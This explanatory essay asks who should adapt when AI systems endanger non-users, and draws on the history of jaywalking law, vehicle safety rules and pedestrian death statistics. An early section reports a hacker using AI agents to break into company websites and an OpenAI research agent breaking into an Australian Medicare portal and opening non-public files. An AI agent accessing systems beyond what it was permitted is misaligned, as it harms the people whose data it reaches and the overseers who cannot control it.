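# Who should adapt when AI systems put the public at risk

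## What the burden of adapting is, and who can carry it

Some technologies endanger people who do not use them. A car can kill a pedestrian, and a factory can pollute the water of a town that buys nothing from it. A society can make the technology safer or expect the people nearby to protect themselves, and most societies do some of each. The burden of adapting is the duty to change one's behaviour, design or spending so that the harm does not happen. A statute may impose it, or it may fall by default on whoever would suffer if nobody else acted. Engineers and lawyers have long argued about who should bear this burden in road and workplace safety. AI systems raise the same question because they can now do damage far from the people who build and run them.

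A hacker could use an AI agent to break into a small medical clinic that has a website, a booking system and a few thousand patient records. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and carries out a long task largely by itself. Attackers already use agents this way. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes how the security researcher Snorre Fagerland watched one hacker's agents try more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks and break into those of more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Two smaller businesses were among the victims that acknowledged a break-in. A successful break-in took around 23 hours and cost about $50, so even a clinic without much money can be worth attacking.

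Five parties have some power over the outcome, and each can plausibly say that another should change. The developer, which trained the model, could have made it refuse to hack or kept it from learning how. The deployer, which puts the model into a service or tool that others use, could watch for attacks and cut them off. Fagerland's hacker ran the agents through Cairn, a free platform whose author told the public that it "was not designed for hacking attacks". The user could stop, as criminal law already requires. The clinic could update its software, pay for expert help or take its records offline. The state could pursue the hacker, regulate the companies or defend the clinic itself.

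The possible answers take two approaches. Rules on the technology make its maker or operator reduce the danger, through design standards, speed limits or conditions on release. Rules on the exposed make endangered people protect themselves or keep away, as jaywalking laws do with pedestrians. The second approach does not need legislation. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), a report on unauthorised AI agents, told hospitals that they "will have to think about security in new ways". This is an expectation, not a law, but a hospital that ignores it will suffer much as if it had broken a rule.

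A large hospital may cope with the burden of adapting, but a small clinic is less likely to, at least if Australia is typical. When the minister Tony Burke launched a new stage of the country's cyber strategy, he said that major businesses had improved hugely and that the key remaining weak points were small business and companies' own staff (Burke (2026), in *Launch of Horizon 2 of Australia's Cyber Security Strategy*).

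### Four burdens that can come apart

To "bear the risk" of AI may mean carrying any of four burdens, and the clinic example shows how easily these can fall on different parties.

The burden of adapting is the work of changing behaviour, which is separate from the burden of paying for harm. Suppose the law leaves adapting to the clinic, which must install security updates within days and teach its receptionists to distrust callers who claim to be the help desk. If the agent gets in anyway, somebody has to pay to rebuild the system, tell the patients and compensate those whose records leaked. A court might make the developer pay, even though the clinic was the one that had to adapt. The clinic's insurer might pay instead, or the hacker, if anyone finds him. The two burdens influence each other, because a party that expects to pay has a motive to take precautions. But a promise to compensate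 the clinic would still leave its staff doing all the work of keeping attackers out.

Proving safety is another separate burden, and who carries it determines what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe. If the public has to prove danger, the model stays on sale until the evidence of harm is good enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite default and proposes that AI companies borrow the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, made by the developer and supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics think they create false assurance. Even a good safety case doesn't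 determine who pays for harm, so the developer could carry the whole burden of proof, turn out to be wrong, and owe the clinic nothing.

In this example, the patients bear the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all precautions. British safety law requires those who create a risk to make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a demanding standard that still leaves some risk in place. No payment can make a leaked diagnosis private again. So although the clinic may adapt, the developer may supply the proof and an insurer may pay, the patients still carry the risk that all of this fails.

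### Who counts as a non-user

The question is about more than efficiency because the patients are non-users, meaning people exposed to a technology's risk who neither operate it nor chose to deal with it. Both conditions must hold for the particular system in question. The clinic may well use an AI scheduling tool, but it is still a non-user of the agent that is trying its passwords.

Roads are the clearest example. *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (Wittasek, 2026) reports that 7,080 of the 39,254 people killed on US roads in 2024 were on foot. Many of them presumably drove on other days, but they were on foot when a car hit them.

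A passenger is harder. She does not operate the car, but she chose to get in, so she is not a non-user of it. If a lorry then runs a red light and hits the car, she is a non-user of the lorry. (A baby in the back seat chose nothing and does meet the definition, even for the family car. That seems right: the parents chose on its behalf.)

Whether a patient is a non-user when her doctor uses AI depends on whether she chose to deal with the AI model. If the doctor runs her scan through the model without telling her, she is a non-user, because she chose only the doctor. If the doctor tells her and offers to read the scan unaided, and she agrees to the software, she has chosen it. A line on page nine of a consent form falls in between, probably nearer to not choosing, since she could hardly refuse what she did not notice.

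A pupil can be both a user and a non-user of AI in one morning. She is a user when she types questions into a chatbot, even if her teacher ordered it, because operating the system is enough. She is a non-user when software grades her essay. New York City's school policy covers both situations. It keeps pupils up to eighth grade away from generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request. The city's schools chancellor (Samuels, in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*) also bars staff from using AI to grade, to monitor behaviour or to make decisions about pupils such as promotion and placement. The ban on AI grading protects pupils as non-users by restricting the people who would operate the system.

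The ban on pupils' own use has attracted more attention. The New York City Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), announced it on September 2, 2026 as a one-year moratorium affecting nearly 600,000 pupils, with exceptions that include assistive technology for pupils with disabilities. Los Angeles announced its own one-year moratorium the same day, which applies to AI use on the district's devices by an estimated 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Both measures restrict people who are exposed to a risk, but these people are exposed because they use AI, so the bans are not a case of making the public adapt to it. Keeping a child off a chatbot is like keeping a child from driving, and has little in common with telling a pedestrian to stay out of the way of cars. The bans also offer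 no model for the clinic, which could not stop the attack by giving up a chatbot.

### Why engineers put self-protection last

Safety engineers have a settled order of preference among precautions, the hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US government's institute for workplace safety research, gives five levels. Elimination removes the hazard. Substitution replaces it with something less dangerous. Engineering controls put a barrier between the hazard and the worker. Administrative controls change how people work, through training or limits on access, and protective equipment is what the worker wears. NIOSH wrote this for employers, so carrying it over to the clinic takes some interpretation:

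| Level | Workplace example from NIOSH | A counterpart for the clinic | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Withhold a model that can run such an attack | Developer |
| Substitution | Plant-based ink in place of solvent-based ink | Release a model with weaker hacking skills | Developer |
| Engineering controls | Protective barriers, ventilation | Filters that halt an attack in progress | Developer or deployer |
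| Administrative controls | Training, limits on access to machinery | Identity checks on users, drills for clinic staff | Deployer or clinic |
| Protective equipment | Gloves, respirators | The clinic's own firewall, updates and backups | Clinic |

NIOSH ranks the levels by how much effort they require from people. The upper three work without significant human interaction. The lower two need "significant and ongoing effort" from workers and supervisors. Gloves, for example, protect only those who wear them correctly every time. Employers must still provide protective equipment while better controls are being developed or where nothing else is enough, but NIOSH objects to relying on equipment alone when other effective options exist.

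The physician William Haddon, who had been the first head of the US federal road-safety agency, reached much the same view by studying injuries. In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) call a protection passive if it works without the individual's cooperation and active if it doesn't. Purifying the public water supply is a passive protection, as is an airbag. Active protections include requiring people to boil their own water and the car seat belts of the time.

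The evidence on seat belts was discouraging. Researchers showed a series of professionally made television messages on one of a town's two cable systems, but belt use did not rise among its viewers. Warning buzzers in 1972 cars had no substantial effect either, because most people found ways around them. In 1974 cars, a lock kept the engine from starting until the people in front had handled their belts in the right order. About half the drivers of those cars wore belts, against a quarter in cars without the lock, but nearly half were still unprotected. *Passive vs. Active = Life vs. Death* (1975) extends the claim to the whole history of public health and argues that car makers too often picked the active solution when safety standards left them a choice. Belt use rose a long way in later decades, once states made it compulsory and the police enforced the law, so the low figures of the 1970s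 show what persuasion and gadgets could do, not the most that active protection can achieve.

Both rankings order measures by reliability, so the low place they give to self-protection by the exposed does not settle who ought to carry the burden. Baker and Haddon say explicitly that the cause of a crash should not dictate the remedy. They favour airbags and good guardrails partly because these save people in crashes that drunk drivers start, sometimes including the drunk drivers themselves. A ranking by fairness would probably not start with such measures. Their water example also sets fault aside, since the waterworks purifies the supply and neither the townspeople nor whoever polluted the river does anything.

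Suppose the clinic's software supplier began to repair every customer's system overnight, with no work from the clinic. That protection would be passive and perhaps very good, even though the AI developer had changed nothing. An argument that the developer should carry the burden therefore needs, in addition to the hierarchy of controls, a premise about who created the danger, who profits from it or who can remove it most cheaply.

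The upper levels may also not transfer well to AI. NIOSH wants engineering controls that users cannot modify or interfere with. A guardrail meets that standard because drivers don't search it for weak points, as hackers do with an AI model's filters. Fagerland's hacker appears to have used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek alongside Anthropic's Claude Code, and DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and alter them, including their safeguards. Because users can alter the filters on such models, those filters are closer to warnings than to engineering controls.

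### Which risks of frontier AI reach non-users

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualified two years ago may be ordinary now. Nearly everyone is exposed to the risks of these models, but only a handful of companies build them, so rules on the technology would put the burden of adapting on far fewer parties than rules on the people exposed.

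Buhl and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes that cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack can reach that scale if it targets a power grid instead of a clinic, and so can a biological weapon that a model helps someone make. An engineered disease would spread to people with no connection to the model or its user, and they could do little to protect themselves beyond wearing masks and isolating until a vaccine or treatment arrived.

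Individual cases of fraud and fake images fall below that threshold, though they are probably the harms that most non-users will encounter. A scammer uses a cloned voice to ask a grandfather for money. Someone circulates a fake nude picture of a woman who has never used the program that made it. Her only precaution would be to keep every photograph of herself off the internet, which she can't ensure because other people post photographs of her too.

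Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they fail to stop it. A small instance has already occurred at a health agency. The Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). *Could the Australian health service website hack happen here?* (The Irish Times, 2026) called it the first publicly reported breach of a government website by an AI agent. The agent was an OpenAI research model, and OpenAI was its developer, deployer and user, so there was no outside criminal to deter. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. According to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026), the break-in happened on June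 18 and OpenAI told the agency on September 10. If the agency learned of the breach only from that notice, it could not adapt to it for twelve weeks.

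## How streets in America and Europe came to be governed differently

Cars forced societies to decide who should adapt about a century before AI agents did. In 1910 most people in American cities expected drivers to adapt, but by 1930 most expected pedestrians to. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) traces this change through the history of the word "jaywalker".

### When the driver had to adapt

Before the car, a city street was open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct other people. Children played in it, vendors sold from pushcarts, and pedestrians crossed wherever they liked. Norton finds that around 1910 most people, including many motorists, held a driver who went faster than a horse solely responsible for any resulting harm. This was a problem for the car trade, because much of a car's appeal was its speed.

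Lawmakers and judges mostly took the same view. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles per hour. A municipal judge ruled in 1913 that Chicago's streets belonged "to the city, not to the automobilists", and an Illinois court later struck down a city's requirement that pedestrians cross at right angles or on crosswalks. Juries went further, and a safety expert explained in 1923 that the average juror made the car's owner pay, whoever had caused the accident. No statute required this, but the effect was close to what French and Dutch law now require.

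Cincinnati was an exception, confining pedestrians to sidewalks and crosswalks as early as 1917, according to Cincinnati Magazine. The same laws limited cars to 8 mph downtown and 15 mph in residential districts. Police soon arrested a schoolteacher for the way she crossed after getting off a streetcar. Elsewhere, such rules tended to fail because people ignored them. When Kansas City police tried to keep pedestrians out of the roadway, some women hit officers with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

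### The Cincinnati vote

Drivers ignored the speed limits too, so some city residents wanted a limit built into the car. In 1923 Cincinnati voted on an ordinance that would have required every car in the city to have a governor, a device that shut off the engine at 25 mph. The ordinance regulated the technology, and was close to what Baker and Haddon would later call a passive protection.

Norton reports that 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for the proposal. But Cincinnati Magazine gives the vote as 14,012 in favour and 92,427 against, a defeat of nearly seven to one. If both sources are right, the proposal had three times as many signatures as votes in favour. Many signers may have lacked conviction or changed their minds during the campaign, but the signature count may also be too high.

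The opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors and bought full-page advertisements warning that the ordinance would build "a wall around the city". The supporters had $1,392.66, all of it from Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. The opponents also pointed out, reasonably, that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill as fast as the wheels would turn.

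Norton describes a campaign by terrified car interests and says they learned from the result to fight for the car's place in the city. But the opposition also included the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council, which had no obvious reason to help the car dealers. So the vote is poor evidence that industry money alone swayed the public. It does show that few voters would accept a cap on every car, though nobody had asked them whether pedestrians should give up the roadway.

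Governors kept some support among the police chiefs who had to enforce speed limits. In a survey that the magazine *American City* published in 1926, 318 chiefs favoured them and 161 opposed them. The limits the chiefs suggested averaged about 35 mph, which was higher than Cincinnati's reformers had wanted.

### How an insult became custom, law and street design

A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Pedestrians had been calling reckless motorists "joy riders", and by 1909 Chicago's chauffeurs were replying that their joy riding would harm nobody if there were less jaywalking. Many people found "jaywalker" offensive. When New York's police commissioner applied it in 1915 to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name".

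The motor industry's model for ridiculing pedestrians came from factories. New workmen's compensation laws had made employers responsible for accidents at work, and safety posters then shifted some of that responsibility back to workers by ridiculing a fictional one called Otto Nobetter, who maimed himself every week. City safety campaigns, which local car interests helped to fund and shape, used similar methods on pedestrians. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa suit shouted at careless walkers through a megaphone. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled people into mock outdoor courtrooms. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable when traffic was horse-drawn but that "conditions have changed!" At a New York parade, a clown let a slow Model T hit him again and again.

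Pedestrians tried to return the insult with "jay driver". The American Automobile Association (AAA), the national motorists' club, offered a $25 prize for the best name for a reckless motorist, and "flivverboob" won. Neither name lasted. Norton argues that "jay driver" failed because it had no backer as powerful as the motor industry, and because a man with a car might seem a tyrant but hardly a bumpkin, which is what "jay" meant.

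Alongside the ridicule came a campaign by the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, to change how newspapers reported crashes. The Chamber gave reporters blank accident forms, collected the completed ones and sent its own statistics back to the papers. Before any forms had come in, its spokesman, George Graham, announced that most would show the pedestrian at fault. By November 1924 a New York traffic magistrate had noticed that it was "now the fashion" to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles with the word "jaywalker" in all the years up to 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone. The timing fits the campaign, though Norton does not claim to prove that car advertising bought the papers' opinions.

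Los Angeles then turned the new custom into law. A traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft an ordinance, which took effect in January 1925. Downtown pedestrians had to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. Where there was no signal, they could raise a hand to stop traffic. The *Los Angeles Times* said this right went unused because "no pedestrian believed" the cars would stop.

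The local automobile club persuaded Los Angeles to delay enforcing its traffic code until a week of nightly radio talks had prepared the public. Even then, the police mostly blew whistles at offenders and let the crowd laugh at them. This avoided antagonising people and kept cases away from judges, who might have ruled that the common law still gave pedestrians an equal right to the roadway. Arrests came months later, when most people were already complying. With help from the US Department of Commerce, car interests spread the code to cities across the country.

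Schools taught the new rule to children. In Detroit in 1925, 1,300 pupils watched the trial of a twelve-year-old for jaywalking, and a student jury sentenced him to wash blackboards for a week. The rule also shaped construction. Los Angeles voters approved a bond issue for pedestrian tunnels near schools, and the automobile club chose the first forty sites. The tunnels protected children and, as the club's representative said, sped up the traffic above them. Norton argues that highways could be built in cities only after people had accepted that streets were for cars.

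Other historians think that Americans simply preferred to drive. The Cincinnati vote gives them some support, as does the Los Angeles club's admission that its rules were easy to sell to a "motor-minded" population. Both accounts are probably partly right, since a growing number of drivers wanted room and an organised industry made the people in their way look foolish.

### American jaywalking law loosens

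Street design can make the pedestrian's duty hard to fulfil. According to *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026), wide main roads with few crosswalks encourage people to cross between junctions. The paper also finds that police disproportionately stopped Black pedestrians for jaywalking from 2018 to 2022.

California's legislature responded in 2022 with Assembly Bill 2147, which limits enforcement to crossings that create an immediate hazard. In 2021, Virginia had already barred the police from stopping someone for jaywalking alone, and Nevada had replaced its criminal penalty with a civil fine. New York City legalised mid-block crossing in 2024. These reforms reduce the power of the police more than they change who must adapt. Californians can now cross an empty road without getting a ticket, but they still have a legal duty to take care for their own safety, and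 the law did not make the roads narrower.

### Europe's mixture of liability, low speeds and fines

European governments protected pedestrians inconsistently at first. Britain abolished its speed limit for cars in 1930, then introduced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas in 1935. Many of the measures that now distinguish Europe date from the 1970s or later. Campaigns in that period, such as the Dutch *Stop de Kindermoord* ("stop the child murder"), demanded streets where children could play safely, much as a Milwaukee schoolteacher had in 1920.

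Great Britain has no general jaywalking offence. Pedestrians must stay off motorways and obey a police officer who is directing traffic, but most of the Highway Code's other rules for them are advisory. Since January 2022 the Code has included a rule that drivers should give way to people waiting to cross at a junction. But in court, an injured pedestrian generally has to prove that the driver was negligent, and a judge can reduce her damages if she was careless too.

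France has nearly the reverse arrangement. Under the *loi Badinter* of July 5, 1985, the driver's insurer must compensate an injured pedestrian for bodily harm unless the pedestrian's own inexcusable fault was the only cause of the accident. Victims under 16 or over 70 lose this right only if they deliberately sought the injury. But the French highway code also requires pedestrians to use a crossing if there is one within 50 metres, and those who don't can be fined €4. France therefore expects pedestrians to do some of the adapting, although the motorist's side bears nearly all the cost of their injuries.

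Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act of 1994 makes the owner or keeper of a motor vehicle liable to pedestrians and cyclists unless the crash was due to force majeure, which is very hard to prove. Under rules that the Dutch Supreme Court developed in the early 1990s, a child under 14 recovers full damages and an older victim at least half, unless the victim acted deliberately or with recklessness close to intent. A later section on economics considers whether such strict liability also makes drivers more careful.

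Other countries fine pedestrians as well. Germany charges €5 for walking against a red light, or €10 if an accident results. Poland forbids crossing elsewhere when a marked crossing is less than 100 metres away, and since 2021 it has also banned using a phone while crossing. Germany's red-light rule applies even on an empty street at night, which makes it stricter than California's current rule.

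In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Lewis (2026) explains in *Pedestrian Safety and Vehicle Regulatory Capture* that the policy does not allow life and health to be traded for other benefits. The Swedish government's bill accepted that people would keep making mistakes, and it gave final responsibility to those who design the road system rather than only dividing it between driver and pedestrian. For example, if a child runs out after a ball, the designers should have kept traffic there slow enough for her to survive.

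Low speed limits follow from this reasoning, although some predate it. The German town of Buxtehude began testing a 30 km/h (about 19 mph) limit in 1983, and Graz in Austria applied the limit to most of its streets in 1992. Brussels made it the default in January 2021. Spain did the same that May for urban streets with one lane in each direction, and Wales adopted a 20 mph default in 2023. The 30 km/h limit is well below the speed at which Cincinnati's governors would have cut the engine.

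American cities have copied Vision Zero too. Lewis thinks mayors adopted the name without its changes to streets and policy. That is a little harsh on New York, which cut its default speed limit to 25 mph in 2014.

### Rules on the car itself

The European Union also regulates how a car treats the people outside it. ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels campaign group, lists the European requirements that the United States lacks. Its main entries for pedestrians, with later American developments added, stand as follows in late 2026:

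| Measure | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on injury to a pedestrian's head and legs | Phased in from December 2005 | Head-impact test proposed in September 2024 |
| Automatic emergency braking for vehicles ahead | All new cars and vans since July 2024 | Due September 2029; proposed delay to September 2031 |
| Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians | All new cars and vans since July 2026 | Due September 2029; proposed delay to September 2031 |
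| Intelligent speed assistance | All new vehicles since July 2024 | No requirement |
| Speed limiters on heavy lorries | Since the 1990s | Proposal withdrawn in July 2025 |

Intelligent speed assistance detects the local speed limit and warns the driver or eases off the accelerator. The driver can override it, so it is much less restrictive than the device Cincinnati rejected. The limiter on a European lorry is a true governor because it caps the vehicle's speed.

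The two systems also place the burden of proof differently. In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, while American makers certify their own vehicles without prior approval.

The American rule on emergency braking is stricter than the European one, as ETSC acknowledges, but it is not yet in force. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians both by day and in the dark, and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade group, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February.

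The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that wrote the rule, proposed the two-year delay in late November 2026. According to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the agency's administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that the same government was hurrying driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking, onto the road.

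The proposed head-impact test would fire dummy heads at a car's hood, in sizes from a small child's to an adult's. NHTSA added provisions so that pickups and large SUVs would have to protect pedestrians too. More than two years later, the agency does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), a law firm's survey from July, does not mention it and finds that most work unrelated to driverless cars has become a lower priority.

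Consumer ratings have got further. NHTSA first proposed to rate cars on pedestrian protection in 2015, then suspended the plan during the first Trump administration. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) revived it, using test devices from Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme. The ratings were due to begin with 2026 models, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for at least a year's delay, partly because the agency had not published its test procedures. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) delayed them by one year. In the first published results, 102 models from ten makers met the criteria, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*.

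A rating does not require carmakers to change their cars. In its notice, NHTSA defends the approach by citing forward collision warning. About 6 per cent of vehicles met the programme's standard when the agency added it in 2011, and 92 per cent did in 2023. But a collision warning protects the person who buys the car, and buyers may care less about a softer hood, which protects a stranger. The case for a binding rule is therefore stronger for pedestrian protection than for most of what the programme rates.

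### The dispute over mutual recognition

In August 2025 the EU and the United States said in a joint statement on trade that they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. Taken literally, this would allow a car that meets only the American rules to be sold in the EU without the pedestrian protection that European makers must provide.

Safety groups felt misled. They had written to the European Commission that July, and the Commission had replied that safety standards were not up for negotiation and that talks would cover only easier paperwork, such as accepting test results where the requirements were identical. *European Commission reneges on road safety promises*, from the European Cyclists' Federation (ECF), compares that reply with the final text. ETSC's *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe’s roads* (2025) called the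 statement a political choice to put trade convenience ahead of lives. Lory's *Unfair competition?* reports that ETSC's spokesman also feared that manufacturers still required to meet European standards would complain of unfair competition and press for lower standards.

Some American pickups already reach Europe by another route. Individual Vehicle Approval, which the EU intended for niche vehicles, lets an importer register a vehicle without meeting every rule for mass-market models. *EU cave in on vehicle trade rules will cost European lives*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment, counted 157 imports of three large pickup models through this procedure in 2019 and about 1,700 in 2024, still a tiny share of European sales. *EU rules on pick-up trucks draw US automaker pushback* (Vimal, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Commission proposed to tighten the procedure, and that by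 April 2026 American carmakers and the US ambassador to the EU were objecting.

The tariff part of the bargain has gone ahead. The European Parliament's *EU-US trade* (2026) records the final approval of the EU's tariff laws in June 2026. Progress on recognizing car standards has been slower. Before the June vote, a Commission spokesperson told WardsAuto that the two sides had not yet agreed on recognition and that the EU would change its approval systems once they had. They do not appear to have agreed since, so a mass-market American car must still meet European pedestrian rules to be sold in the EU.

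## What road deaths show about the two approaches

American roads became more dangerous for pedestrians between 2013 and 2022, while roads in most other rich countries became safer. The US rate rose by 50 per cent, from 1.55 to 2.33 pedestrian deaths per 100,000 people, while 27 other high-income countries had a median fall of 24.7 per cent. *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, by Naumann, West and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), calculated these rates from the yearly deaths that countries report to an international crash database. It left out countries with fewer than a million people and any that had changed how they count deaths.

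It is tempting to credit Europe's rules on cars and to blame America's habit of expecting pedestrians to look out for themselves. The evidence supports that explanation only in part. Results varied a great deal even among countries with similar rules:

| Country | Pedestrian deaths, 2013 | Pedestrian deaths, 2022 | Rate per 100,000, 2013 | Rate per 100,000, 2022 | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
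| United States | 4,911 | 7,768 | 1.55 | 2.33 | +50.0% |
| Canada | 309 | 295 | 0.88 | 0.76 | −13.8% |
| Poland | 1,140 | 460 | 3.00 | 1.22 | −59.2% |
| Czechia | 162 | 85 | 1.54 | 0.81 | −47.5% |
| Sweden | 42 | 25 | 0.44 | 0.24 | −45.5% |
| Germany | 557 | 368 | 0.69 | 0.44 | −36.1% |
| United Kingdom | 405 | 401 | 0.63 | 0.59 | −6.1% |
| France | 465 | 488 | 0.73 | 0.74 | +1.8% |
| Netherlands | 51 | 62 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +16.0% |
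| Ireland | 31 | 43 | 0.67 | 0.85 | +26.4% |

In 2013, the American rate was almost identical to Czechia's and just over half of Poland's. By 2022, it was the highest among all 28 countries.

Naumann and colleagues describe these trends but do not test what caused them. They had to calculate pedestrian death rates per person because few countries have data on how far people walk. They also did not adjust for age, which makes countries with many old people look worse because old people are more likely to die as pedestrians. Neither problem is likely to explain a 50 per cent rise within one country in nine years.

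The American figures have improved since then. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, 7 per cent fewer than in 2024 and the third yearly fall in a row. California accounts for nearly half of the latest fall, and the total is still 5 per cent above the 2019 level. The European Union had about 19,400 road deaths of all kinds in 2025, 3 per cent fewer than the year before, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*. The Commission puts the pedestrian share at 18 per cent, or about 3,500 people. In a population of some 450 million, that implies about 0.8 pedestrian deaths per 100,000 people, against 1.97 in the United States.

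Pedestrians also make up 18 per cent of American road deaths, which suggests that the United States has neglected other road users too. Road deaths per head are about three times as high there as in the median country in the CDC comparison, and the ratio is about the same for pedestrians alone. Europeans probably walk more, so despite the equal shares, the risk per mile on foot may be much higher in the United States. The recent rise has been steeper for pedestrians, whose death rate went up by 50 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent for everyone else on American roads.

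Americans have expected pedestrians to keep out of the way since the 1920s, so that custom alone can't explain a rise in deaths that began only around 2009. Before that, deaths had been falling. *Examining 12 Years of Pedestrian Injuries and Fatalities in Wichita, Kansas* cites an eleven-country study by Buehler and Pucher, in which the American rate fell by 35 per cent from 1990 to 2014. This was the smallest fall of the eleven, compared with 49 per cent in Canada and 75 per cent in Australia. The old custom may still have left Americans more exposed, since roads built on the assumption that nobody will walk there give pedestrians little protection when cars or drivers become more dangerous. That explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with these statistics.

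### How much taller vehicles explain

American vehicles did change, with SUVs, vans and pickups rising from about half of new vehicles in 2012 to 79 per cent in 2022. A low hood usually hits an adult's legs, whereas a tall one is more likely to hit the chest or head.

Tyndall (2024), in *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*, matched US crash records with vehicle dimensions to estimate the risk that a pedestrian hit by a vehicle would die. A 10 cm increase in front-end height was associated with a 22 per cent higher risk of death, with the circumstances of the crash held constant. Tyndall estimates that capping front-end height at 1.25 metres would save 509 lives a year.

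Hu, Monfort and Cicchino (2024), in *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*, reached a similar result from 17,897 crashes in seven states. They measured each model's front end from photographs. Pedestrians hit by vehicles with tall fronts were about 45 per cent more likely to die than those hit by vehicles with low, sloping ones. Blunt, medium-height fronts raised the risk by about 26 per cent. The link between front-end height and pedestrian deaths seems fairly secure, although drivers of tall vehicles may differ from other drivers in ways that neither study could measure.

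Larger vehicles explain only a small part of the national rise in pedestrian deaths. A *New York Times* investigation attributed 200 to 400 extra pedestrian deaths a year to taller and heavier vehicles, according to ETSC's *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* (2026). That is about a tenth of the recent increase, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs*. The newspaper's estimate of the danger per inch is roughly half of Tyndall's. Tyndall's earlier work, as reported in Streetsblog USA's *The Troubling Tie Between Big Cars and Pedestrian Deaths* (2021), implies that holding SUVs at their share in 2000 would have saved 1,084 lives over twenty years, or about 54 a year. These estimates are based on different scenarios, so they need not agree. But even 509 lives a year is less than a fifth of the increase between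 2013 and 2022, which was 2,857 deaths a year.

Jackson and colleagues report that 4 per cent of recorded crashes with pedestrians were fatal in 2015, and 10.1 per cent in 2024. They suggest bigger vehicles as one reason. But by Tyndall's estimate, the average front end would have had to rise by almost half a metre in those nine years to produce this increase, and the average hood is now only about 90 cm high. Deaths rose by 29 per cent, so the number of recorded crashes must have roughly halved, perhaps because people walked less or reported fewer minor collisions.

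The rules that the United States lacks would have saved even fewer lives. NHTSA expected its proposed head-impact test to save 67 people a year, about 1 per cent of the country's pedestrian deaths. The test would make hoods softer but not lower, so it would do little for someone hit in the chest by a tall grille. Europe's long-standing test is similar, so the lack of one in the United States probably explains very little of the gap. Automatic braking and intelligent speed assistance can hardly explain it either, because the EU did not require them on all new cars until 2024 or later, after the CDC comparison ends.

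Europe hasn't stopped its cars from growing either. ETSC reports that hoods there have been rising by about half a centimetre a year. The campaign groups Transport & Environment and Clean Cities project that around 2,600 more pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users will die by 2040 than if new cars shrank back to their size in the early 2010s.

A vehicle rule can even endanger pedestrians if regulators consider only the occupants. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, gives the example of roof strength in *Could Blind Spots in Larger Vehicles Be Putting Pedestrians and Cyclists* (2026). Federal standards call for roofs that protect people in a rollover. Many carmakers responded by thickening the pillars beside the windshield, which can block the driver's view of someone crossing. The US Department of Transportation has not yet settled on a way to measure what a driver can see.

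### Canada and the European exceptions

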